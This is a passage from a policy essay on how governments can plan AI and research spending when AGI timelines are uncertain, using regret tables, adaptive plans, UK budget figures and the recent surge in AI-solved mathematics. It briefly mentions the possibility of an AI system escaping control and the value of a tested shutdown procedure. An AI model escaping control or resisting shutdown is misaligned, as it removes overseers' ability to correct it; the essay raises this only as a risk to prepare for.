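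The result also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes an international halt to AI development, which would cost 10 if AGI was going to arrive early and 60 if not. The lowest possible cost for an early arrival falls from 30 to 10, so the maximum regret of core preparation rises from 15 to 35. Full preparation still has a maximum of 25. The government rejects the halt, which has a maximum of 60, but adding it to the list has changed the government's choice from core preparation to full preparation. Anyone who uses this rule should check that reasonable changes to the list don't change the answer.

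### When the warning comes too late

Core preparation is a staged plan, so its early cost is 45 only if the trigger occurs while there is still time to expand. If the trigger comes too late, the cost might be 90. The plan's maximum regret would then be 60, and full preparation would have the lowest maximum regret, at 25.

The two rules treat an unreliable trigger differently. The regret rule gives a late warning full weight if the government accepts that one could happen. Under the expected-cost rule, the choice depends on the probability of a late warning and the chance of an early arrival. With the panel's odds, core preparation is cheaper on average unless the chance of a late warning exceeds 78%. If the odds of early, middle and late arrival are instead 40%, 40% and 20%, a 6% chance of a late warning is enough to make full preparation cheaper on average.

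People who expect AGI soon therefore have the most to lose from a poor warning system. They also have reason to doubt they will get a good one, because in Li and colleagues' model, a response that takes a year to prepare has to begin before AI takes over all AI research.

### Planning under deep uncertainty

The regret rule goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, who described it around 1950 as a rule of thumb for groups that are vague about probabilities. He recommended it only where everyone is sure that at least one plan's largest possible loss is acceptably small. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) made it the basis of a method for long-range policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They acknowledged that, under the rule, a view held by one person counts as much as one held by a thousand, that people can manipulate the result by lying about what they expect, and that a very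 unlikely disaster can outweigh everything else.

Lempert and colleagues therefore look for robust policies rather than applying the rule mechanically. A robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a plan fails. Analysts then repair the plan or calculate how far the probabilities would have to move before a different plan became better. The 43% figure above came from such a calculation. In a trial on global economic development and the environment over the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust, and one that could change as costs became clear did better.

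*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Californian water agency used the method. The agency had adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures and found that it failed in nearly 120, meaning that its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It typically failed when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water supplies more than expected. Keeping the same early steps, but checking every five years and correcting any large gap between supply and demand, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose that approach and added more recycling and storage, which cut them to 25.

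Almost all of the improvement came from the promise to check and adjust. But the agency had an easy case, since water shortages build up over years and reservoir levels are easy to measure. A five-year review would be too infrequent for a technology whose leading forecasters changed their predicted dates by a year or more between August and November.

In their other example, changing a single assumption reversed the conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it eventually did. Two government agencies had calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that if the guarantee lapsed and a large attack followed, Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues varied that assumption from no compensation to full compensation, along with 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved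 taxpayers money in most of the range.

Flood and water-supply planners have developed the staged plan further. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), the paper that introduced one such method, advises planners to form a strategic vision of the future, commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones.

In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) describe a planning method that is attractive when dates are unknown. Every action eventually stops meeting its goal as conditions change, and they call that moment an adaptation tipping point. A sea wall, for instance, works until the sea rises past a certain height, and planners can estimate that height without knowing when the sea will reach it. They draw the possible sequences of actions in a diagram like a metro map and choose signals for when to switch from one sequence to another.

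In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, accepts that considering a range of scenarios is good practice but says it will not prevent failures of prediction. For example, American engineers designed the Abrams tank to fight the Soviet Union, but the army later used it in Iraq, where it burned more fuel than supply lines could easily deliver and was vulnerable to roadside bombs. Danzig advises defence planners to speed up their decisions but leave some of them until late in a project. They should also buy adaptable equipment that they don't expect to keep for long, and tolerate some duplication so that they have several possible responses to a surprise.

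His warning also applies to the three-plan example, because each of its three columns describes a future in which AGI arrives at some date and people recognise it. If AI transforms some industries and barely changes others, none of the columns will apply, and a government with skilled staff and money it can redirect will cope better than one with a detailed plan for AGI.

Google DeepMind takes a similar approach to its own safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the date as uncertain and AGI before 2030 as plausible. It therefore recommends that developers have "anytime" safety measures, which they can apply whenever needed, alongside research that might take many years to produce something better.

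### Rubin's test of immediate benefit

In *Beneficial Precaution*, the law professor Edward Rubin (2020) asks what policymakers should do when specialists disagree about a coming catastrophe and nobody outside the field can judge between them. He looks for precautions that would be worth taking even if no singularity came. He uses climate change as a precedent and says specialists disagreed about it for about three decades. Governments could have spent that time on renewable energy, public transport and intelligent buildings, which have benefits of their own.

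Rubin fears that the singularity would bring extreme inequality and mass unemployment that could destroy democracy. He recommends retraining unemployed people for service jobs, spending more on the arts, and changing education to prepare people for leisure as well as work.

The three-plan example shows why this approach is appealing. If core preparation brings benefits worth 10 whatever happens, its costs fall to 35, 5 and 0. It then never costs more than waiting and usually costs far less, so policymakers can choose it over waiting without a forecast.

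Few measures are that good, however. Retraining people for service work helps only if that work is not automated, and arts funding does not protect against an AI system that escapes control. Some important precautions, such as a tested procedure for shutting down a dangerous system, may have no benefit until the danger appears. Rubin's test helps find the easy measures, but a government that relied on it alone would neglect the ones it might need most.

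### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn would ask of a policy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that superintelligence will come this century and ask which qualities of a policy would matter more in that case than they do today. They argue that the special circumstances of superintelligence should push people with very different values in the same direction, each from their own starting point. They leave open how much equality or liberty a society should have. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical picture in which every point has an arrow.

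Four of their criteria are about making the total benefit as large as possible:

- Progress should be fast enough for people alive today to share in the benefits.
- Developers should have safety methods that work without excessive cost or delay, and reasons to use them.
- If only drastic measures could prevent a global catastrophe, somebody should be able to take them in time.
- Political systems should stay orderly while everything around them changes.

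Another group of criteria is about who gets the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so Bostrom and colleagues think fairness entitles her to a share of the gains. Since nobody yet knows who will win or lose, most people also have a selfish reason to agree in advance to share the gains, much as they buy insurance.

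According to one calculation, 5% of world output could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, so six doublings at that pace would take two centuries. At 30% annual growth, which economists call explosive, they would take about 16 years. A promise to share gains on that scale costs a government little today, and nothing if the gains never come.

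The criteria can conflict. Preventing a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance or one dominant authority, yet Bostrom and colleagues also want power to remain widely spread. Fast progress may leave less time for safety work. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence is coming, so their criteria help a government judge what a plan should achieve if it arrives, but not how much to spend on the plan while its arrival is uncertain.

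### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Military staff prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and takes years to prepare for. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a proposed policy would lower that to 10% or leave it at 20%. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a different investment policy or a treaty would change the expected date.

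They also match the timing of a policy to its purpose. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in pre-release tests, and support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait for evidence of lost jobs or falling wages, but a government may need years to pass laws on unemployment insurance and build up retraining programmes, so it has to start that work before the evidence appears.

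Researchers disagree about how binding triggers should be. Sarma and colleagues want governments to set explicit triggers for reconsidering their plans, but they warn against automatic responses. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed, partly because people disputed what each one meant. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that governments and companies should commit to responses in advance, because otherwise they will be paralysed or improvise in a crisis.

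The example gives some support to advance commitment. A late warning adds 45 to the cost of core preparation. A false alarm adds about 15 if AGI comes late, because the government pays for full preparation it didn't need. On these numbers, the government should accept several false alarms to avoid one late warning. A long debate about what the trigger means also uses up the warning time. The comparison would change if the response were a halt to AI development, which would be far more expensive to order by mistake.

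A plan also needs people who can carry it out. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that public bodies have to change their routines, data practices and organisation before they can use or oversee AI well. Those changes are slow, so they should come first in a staged plan. If the company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, much of this preparation will not be finished in time. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting at once with whatever a government can finish quickly.

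### Whether precaution can justify any expense

The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too late is a worse mistake than preparing too soon. A government that prepares in the 2020s for AGI that arrives in 2050 has paid early for skilled staff and testing facilities, which are useful anyway. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and the government is unprepared, it could face dangerous systems with no safeguards. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument but warn that, taken to extremes, it could justify almost any spending, because someone can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

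If the loss from waiting in the example's early-arrival case were 10,000 instead of 100, waiting would look terrible even to the firm sceptic. The choice between full and core preparation would not change, because both avoid the catastrophe. A larger disaster is a reason to prepare effectively, but extra spending needs separate evidence that it reduces the risk further. That evidence may exist. If full preparation cut the chance of the 10,000 loss by one percentage point more than core preparation did, it would reduce the expected loss in an early arrival by a further 100.

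A government that sought only to minimise its worst possible cost would choose full preparation, whose highest cost is 30, however unlikely early arrival was. Legal versions of the precautionary principle are usually milder. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* discusses, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, governments still have to compare costs with benefits.

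Delay can also be deadly because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, superintelligence might bring medicine that saves people who are now alive. Anyone who counts extreme possibilities should therefore count the good ones too. "Better safe than sorry" is then no help in deciding whether to delay, since it applies both to the dangers of AI and to the danger of missing its benefits.

### Whether early rules protect the largest companies

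Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups, so an early rule may protect the firms it was meant to restrain. Sarma and colleagues add that rules can obstruct open-source developers and people who use AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), accuses some company leaders of calling for regulation in order to create a cartel.

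This is a good argument against only some kinds of preparation. Hiring experts, testing AI systems and planning for job losses put hardly any burden on start-ups. Licences and mandatory safety procedures do, so a government that takes the objection seriously can leave these rules for the second stage of its plan, or exempt small firms. It still has to draft them early. Bostrom and colleagues warn that governments may rush through badly designed rules in a period of very rapid change, and rules that officials write in a panic with help from the largest companies are the most likely to favour those companies.

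### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AGI can affect how soon it is developed. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips. The chip industry then used it as the baseline for its technology plans, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI can likewise attract the money and staff that bring it closer, while a frightening forecast can lead governments to slow development, making the forecast wrong.

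Some forecasters benefit from these effects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. It also finds that promoters conveniently describe AGI both as close enough to require immediate investment and light regulation and as a distant certainty that no missed deadline can disprove. But fundraising cannot explain why independent forecasters and measured trends have moved in the same direction.

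Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself. If states and companies think somebody is bound to build it, each has a reason to get there first, and the resulting race may produce AGI.

A government's plan can change when AGI is likely to arrive, which complicates the expected-cost rule. Suppose the odds of early, middle and late arrival are 30%, 40% and 30%. Core preparation then has an expected cost of 22.5, against 26.5 for full preparation. If rivals see the core plan, conclude that AGI is near and speed up until the odds are 50%, 40% and 10%, the expected cost of core preparation rises to 29.5. Each plan therefore needs its own set of probabilities. A shared forecast can also help countries coordinate safety research and regulation, as Moore's law helped chip companies coordinate investment.

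### Disputes that more data may not settle

All these methods become easier to use if evidence gradually narrows the range of dates. Fisher and Severini doubt that it will, because they think the main disputes are philosophical. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. They say that three questions underlie the technical arguments and that nobody can settle them by scientific proof: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or slow down. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who called himself "mildly depressed", as saying that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in mood.

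Forecasters on both sides have been overconfident. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal use to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-curves, but his long-range forecast was also unreliable. He expected internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, and in the United States it is now about 92%.

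Their conclusion is too strong for some of the questions. Governments need to know whether a machine can do a job or attack a power grid, and they can test that without deciding whether it is truly intelligent. Evidence has also changed the argument about acceleration. Fisher and Severini report the economist Daron Acemoglu's suggestion that AI trained on human behaviour would mostly replicate it, so continual self-improvement might be a mirage. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to describe as replication. Whether the returns to AI research are high enough to cause an intelligence explosion is also an empirical question, though the answer may come too late to be useful.

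Sarma and colleagues think the field may lack shared standards of evidence, as sciences sometimes do before a new theory reorganises them. If so, more data alone might not end the disputes, but they think forecasts would still help by exposing the assumptions that divide people. Fisher and Severini want governments to consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as engineers. That seems sensible for questions about what to value and how to read history, but those scholars have no better record of predicting AI.

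If the disputes are philosophical, governments have more reason to use methods that don't depend on settling them. But someone still has to choose which futures to include in the table, and a determined sceptic will object to the early column. In this example, core preparation is still the best choice without that column, with a maximum regret of 10, against 25 for each of the other plans. Waiting becomes the best choice only for someone who also removes the middle column.

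## Research and innovation policies that make sense now

A government that chooses core preparation must still decide which of the seven main instruments of science, technology and innovation policy to fund first. The choice depends heavily on their lead times, the wait between a decision and its first useful result. Extra money can shorten some lead times, but not the years scientists need to gain experience.

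In the table, "early" means a singularity within about three years, and "late" means one in the 2040s or after. The lead times are rough estimates.

| Instrument | Lead time | Value if early | Value if late | Value if never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing of AI | 1–2 years | Warning before a dangerous release | Experienced staff and better tests | Fewer flaws in ordinary AI products |
| AI safety research | 1–5 years | Only what is finished in time | Time to find better methods | More reliable AI products |
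| Public computing power | 1–3 years | Capacity for tests and defences | Buildings and power supply, but not today's chips | Faster ordinary science |
| General research funding | 3–10 years or more | Little from new projects | Large | Large |
| Skills | Months for courses, 3–8 years for degrees | Only the short courses | A supply of experts | A supply of experts |
| Adoption by firms and public services | 1–10 years | Officials who can use AI in a crisis | Higher productivity in the meantime | Higher productivity |
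| Support for displaced workers | 2–5 years | Large, if already in place | Help that grows with need | Help after ordinary job losses |

### Testing and safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before companies release them, works with those companies on safety, and advises British and allied policymakers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which runs it, planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That was slightly less than the £66 million it received in 2025/26, and only enough to maintain its existing work. A year later the government decided this was too little, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, half the total planned for those four years.

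Ministers can raise a budget quickly, but a testing body also needs staff whom AI companies want to hire, and access to unreleased models. A new office would struggle to negotiate that access during a crisis. If no singularity comes, the same staff can still find security flaws in ordinary AI products, so a testing body is worth having on any timeline.

It also needs some protection from changes of government. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. Without such a law, a later administration could close the centre and lose its staff far faster than anyone could rebuild the organisation.

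Safety research has a less predictable schedule. The AI Security Institute has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside researchers. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes one of the institute's programmes, a £5 million fund launched in 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. If a grant takes six months to award and the work takes two years, a project that applies today will report in mid-2029. That may be too late if a singularity comes early, so a funder should spend part of its money on shorter projects to develop methods that companies could use immediately.

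Defences against specific dangers are easier to justify because they often have other uses. The Treasury's package includes £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for better surveillance and for medicines against priority diseases. All of it would help in a natural epidemic, so it passes Rubin's test of immediate benefit.

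### Computing power and research money

Studying large AI models requires large computers, which few universities can afford. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the UK will expand its AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, twentyfold as part of a £2 billion plan for AI.

Governments must commit money for large computers years ahead. The budget of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, rises from £327 million to £456 million in 2027/28 because a contractual payment for its next supercomputer falls due that year. Chips lose value quickly. If the price of a given amount of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a machine bought today will be worth a quarter of its price in five years. Buildings and power connections take longer to arrange and keep their value, so a government unsure when a singularity might happen can build these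 now and buy the chips in stages.

General research funding is by far the most expensive instrument. DSIT plans to spend £58.5 billion on research and development between 2026/27 and 2029/30. The testing institute's original £240 million is about 0.4% of that. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, will receive £38.6 billion. The UK government describes UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI as its largest single area of investment, although it is about 4% of UKRI's funding.

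DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money attracts £2 of private research spending and eventually produces £8 of net benefits. These are averages over many kinds of research, so they do not show what an extra pound for AI would achieve. Some newer programmes have higher targets. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, ministers describe one in which £500 million of public money should attract £1.5 billion of private money, or £3 for each pound.

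Research programmes take years to mature and lose staff when the money runs out, so Sarma and colleagues want support for research to continue whatever the latest forecasts say. The United States is not following this advice. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded science, but *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that federal research funding as a whole is due to fall in 2027. The size of the 2027 budget is still unsettled. The temporary funding law expires on 11 December 2026, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, a campaign group.

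### Skills, adoption and displaced workers

Britain's £2 billion AI plan also pays for skills, including fellowships, a scholarship scheme and new university courses designed with businesses, according to Highways Magazine. A student who begins a three-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2030, and one who continues to a doctorate will finish around 2034. If AI can do most research by then, narrow technical training will have lost much of its value. Short courses for people already in work and degrees broad enough to be useful in several careers carry less risk.

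The same plan includes an AI Adoption Fund for public services. The need to adopt AI quickly is clearest in cybersecurity, because attackers can use it without first reorganising a public service. Defenders should therefore adopt it early even if forecasts of a singularity are wrong. The Treasury is giving £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million to a "National Cyber Shield" of AI agents that defend computer networks.

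Support for displaced workers has the widest gap between what a government might need and what it has funded. The British package provides £10 million a year, about 30 pence per worker, to study how AI will change jobs, but this money does not cover income support. If 1% of British workers lost their jobs to AI and each received £10,000 in extra help, the total cost would be about £3.4 billion.

A government need not set aside that money now if it starts early on the laws, payment systems and training places. It should also plan for the possibility that training fails. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, comparable new jobs might not appear in time, so people would retrain for vacancies that did not exist. Those workers would then need income for longer than ordinary unemployment insurance lasts.

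### Which instruments depend on a date

Staff to test AI systems, continuous research funding and defences with everyday uses are worth paying for on any timeline. The legal and administrative groundwork for helping displaced workers is also worth paying for, because a recession could create the same need. Safety research is too, though an early date changes which projects a funder should choose.

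Other spending makes sense only if a singularity, or something close to it, comes at a particular time. It would have to come early to justify buying a decade's worth of chips in one year, and late to justify a large new programme of specialised doctorates. Paying millions of people to retrain makes sense only if AI is about to take their current jobs but won't take their new ones for a while.

Governments can therefore split most of the instruments, starting with the cheap part, which often has the longest lead time, and delaying the expensive part until they have evidence. For example, they can arrange a power connection before buying chips, and set up a
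benefit system before paying benefits.

### Whether to postpone research that AI may soon do faster

If AI will make research much faster in a few years, a funder might save time and money by waiting. Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers worked out the best wait in a half-joking 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They considered a long calculation on a computer bought when the work begins. Computing power at a given price was then doubling every 18 months. They found that a researcher with a 40-month calculation could wait two years, buy a faster machine and still finish as early as if they had started immediately.

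Suppose a project would take N years with today's tools, and the speed of research doubles every D years. Someone who waits s years and then uses the tools of that date finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/D)

years. A longer wait increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when

s = c × ln(N/c), where c = D/ln 2

and the work itself then takes exactly c years. Any project that would take less than c should start at once. For the astronomers' computers, c was 26 months.

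If a research project would take ten years with today's tools, and the speed of research doubles every two years as tools improve, a team finishes soonest by waiting 3.6 years before it starts. The work then takes 2.9 years, so the project ends 6.5 years from now. A team that starts now and never changes its tools takes ten years.

But most research teams can change their tools partway through. A team that upgrades continuously finishes after T years, where

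c × (2^(T/D) − 1) = N

For the same project, this gives 4.3 years. The table also includes a team that upgrades only once, at the best moment.

| Plan | Start (year) | Finish (year) | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, never upgrade | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, then never upgrade | 3.6 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Start now, upgrade once after 3.4 years | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Start now, upgrade continuously | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
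| Wait, then upgrade continuously | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

If a team can upgrade its tools during a project, waiting to start never helps it finish sooner. A team that starts now and a team that waits would have the same tools on any given date, but the first would already have done some of the work. Even with only one upgrade, the project finishes about a year earlier than under the best plan without one.

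Waiting does save labour. The team in the last row finishes 1.3 years later than the one above it but does less than half as much work. A funder could therefore reasonably delay research that nobody needs soon and spend the savings on another project, but delay is a poor way to get an answer quickly.

The model assumes that better tools speed up every part of a project. *The Future of Computational Asteroseismology*, a paper about the computer modelling of stars, points out that research includes much besides computing. It adds that scientists can shorten the computing by running many machines at once, without waiting for faster ones.

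Suppose following patients takes three of the ten years, and no tool can shorten that. Waiting for the best moment to start and then doing everything would take 8.4 years. Starting the patient study now and analysing the results with the tools available in three years would take 5.5. So a funder who expects faster AI should start the slow steps immediately and leave the steps that AI will speed up most until last.

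The growth rate is also a guess. *Simulations* (2012), a critical essay on computer simulation that repeats the astronomers' argument, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If a funder delays a ten-year project by 3.6 years and research does not speed up, the project ends after 13.6 years, whereas a team that starts now would finish within ten.

The model also omits anything a project produces before it is finished. Early results can help other researchers choose better questions, and students learn by working on the project. If every funder waited for better tools, fewer people would be developing them.

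Grants should be flexible enough for researchers to move money from salaries to computing, or replace a method that AI has made obsolete, without applying again. A review after about three years would allow at least the single upgrade in the table. DSIT has made its own budget more flexible. It can now carry some money from one year to another, take funds from programmes that underspend and stop supporting work that disappoints. Research teams will benefit only if the funders under DSIT give them the same freedom.

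### What AI-made mathematics changes for research agencies

Progress in mathematics sped up sharply when the tools improved far faster than the model assumes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

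For comparison, an older estimate in AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* put the half-life of well-known conjectures at about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.35% of open problems in six months. The recent pace is roughly ninety times as fast, although the two lists of problems differ and AI Impacts warned of biases in its own list.

The cost has fallen too. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. This fits OpenAI's earlier statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that it found ten solutions in the summer for about $2,000 in total.

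OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. Paying a mathematician for three years costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and people had failed to solve many of these problems for much longer.

An agency that receives a proposal to prove a particular conjecture should therefore try the problem on an AI before paying anybody to work on it. If an attempt costs $1,000 and the grant would cost $300,000, the attempt saves money on average whenever the chance of success is above one in 300. OpenAI's success rate was about one in eleven, counting partial solutions. A grant also trains people and produces ideas besides the proof, so the project may still be worth funding even if the AI solves the problem.

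Proofs are now harder to check and understand than to produce. About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That leaves more than 200 papers for people to read. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. It published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can learn little about how the rest were produced. An agency that funds AI-made research could require such records.

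The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but the speedup is too small to be useful. He expects practical uses to appear if mathematicians understand the new ideas in the papers, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. He acknowledges that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. An agency that prefers to rely on people will have to pay for surveys, seminars and textbooks, which have usually brought researchers less credit than new theorems.

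Mathematicians' reactions support continued funding for basic research. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that mathematics will have to undergo "a massive transformation" as a research discipline. Roman Sauer found that AI had solved two unrelated problems using a technique of his and two papers that developed it. Those papers would have looked narrow to a funding committee, yet they proved useful to AI.

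Other sciences may change more slowly than mathematics. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up fields that rely on reasoning or simulation much more than those that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Laboratories, instruments and clinical trials may therefore become the scarcest part of science, and agencies should start expanding them before AI generates large numbers of hypotheses to test.

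Agencies also have to decide how many computing specialists to train before anyone knows how much work AI will leave for them. Students who avoid computing because they expect AI to take over most programming will have chosen well if it does. But if it does not, and many students have stayed away, there could be too few experts in the early 2030s, and public testing bodies would have trouble competing for them. An agency can reduce this risk fairly cheaply by funding more doctoral places in AI safety and evaluation, where the smaller public bodies need people most, and letting student demand determine the size of ordinary computing courses.

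### Preparations that cannot wait for better AI

The argument for postponing research seems to apply to policy as well. If AI will soon be better than people at analysing problems, governments might leave the hardest questions to it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this would work for only some problems.

One forecast is that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On recent trends, the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because efficiency improves tenfold and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold. If AI did as much research as all human researchers together, a year later it would do 25 times as much, assuming these trends continued. This is a measure of research effort, and progress would speed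 up by much less than 25 times because it is also limited by experiments and time.

To show why speed matters, Forethought imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States would begin the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would think, argue and vote no faster than before, so governments would make many more mistakes.

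Forethought gives two reasons for acting early: some dangers will come before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to deal with them, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, countries and companies may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner will have much less reason to agree afterwards. Slow institutions also need time to reform, however good the advice they receive.

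Its proposals range from practical to speculative:

- spread data centres and the production of chip components across several democracies
- make it more likely that competent and accountable people control the most powerful AI
- build AI tools that help people to reason, negotiate and make decisions
- remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI
- begin designing laws for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space
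- help more people understand what an intelligence explosion would involve

The argument is convincing for anything that depends on consent or trust. An AI may draft a treaty in a minute, but it cannot make parliaments ratify it quickly. The argument is weaker for questions that mainly need analysis, which seem to include the law of property in space. A small study of that today would do no harm, but better AI could probably improve on it quickly. Governments can apply the same distinction to their own plans by starting with work that needs votes, contracts or experienced staff and postponing work that needs only analysis.

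### The case for investing in adoption first

People who expect slow change would spend the money differently. Sarma and colleagues note that money a government spends on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems and useful applications of AI. If slow adoption limits the benefits of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, helping hospitals and small firms use existing systems may do more good than preparing for systems that do not exist.

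An AI adoption programme that raised British output by only 0.1% would add about £3 billion a year, fifty times the testing institute's planned annual budget. Adoption also gives officials first-hand experience of AI, which would be useful however AI develops. Forethought also wants governments to make it easier for officials to use AI.

Public spending may not produce that extra 0.1%, however. Many of the obstacles to adoption are old software, professional rules and habits, which grants do little to change. Companies also have reason to adopt profitable AI without a subsidy, so a subsidy may pay them for something they would have done anyway. They have no comparable reason to fund independent tests of their competitors' models, or a benefit system for workers they might later dismiss. Public money achieves most where companies are least likely to invest. This favours testing and safety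 research, as well as adoption in public services, which have no competitors to force them to modernise.

The two sides compete less for money than for people. Doubling the budget for testing would barely affect a research programme of £58.5 billion. But few engineers can test an advanced AI system, and those who can are also able to install one in a hospital. A government that expects slow change could reasonably assign most of them to public services, as long as it keeps enough in the testing body to notice if change is faster than expected.

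### Options for countries without leading laboratories

Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate and cannot afford to create one. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs at $100 million to $1 billion each in early 2026. Britain recently added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies, and it has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. The £500 million would not pay for one training run at the top of that range, but it can achieve much more in narrower fields, such as chip design or AI for biology.

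Even a country with strong universities still depends on foreign companies. When the Treasury announced its package, Britain's AI minister said the country must not rely entirely on technology built overseas. The new biosecurity laboratory in the same package will use up to £200 million of AI credits from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer some independence. The AI Security Institute tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity tasks and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A smaller country with suitable computers and staff can therefore run AI that is only a few months behind the best closed models, at least in cybersecurity. Criminals can run it too, so after each new closed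 model is released, defenders have only a few months to prepare for attackers with similar capabilities.

This strategy would work much less well in an intelligence explosion. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Developers might also stop releasing open models. A country that relies on open models should therefore seek agreements for access to closed ones while it still has something to offer in return, such as electricity, medical data or parts of the chip supply chain.

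Countries can also offer expertise in testing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, argues that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. A smaller country could specialise further, for example by testing how AI behaves in its own languages or on the type of power grid it shares with its neighbours. Another option is to pool money with other countries. Britain plans to contribute £8.7 billion to European Union programmes, mainly for research, over the four years to 2029/30, about 36 times what it had planned for its own testing institute.

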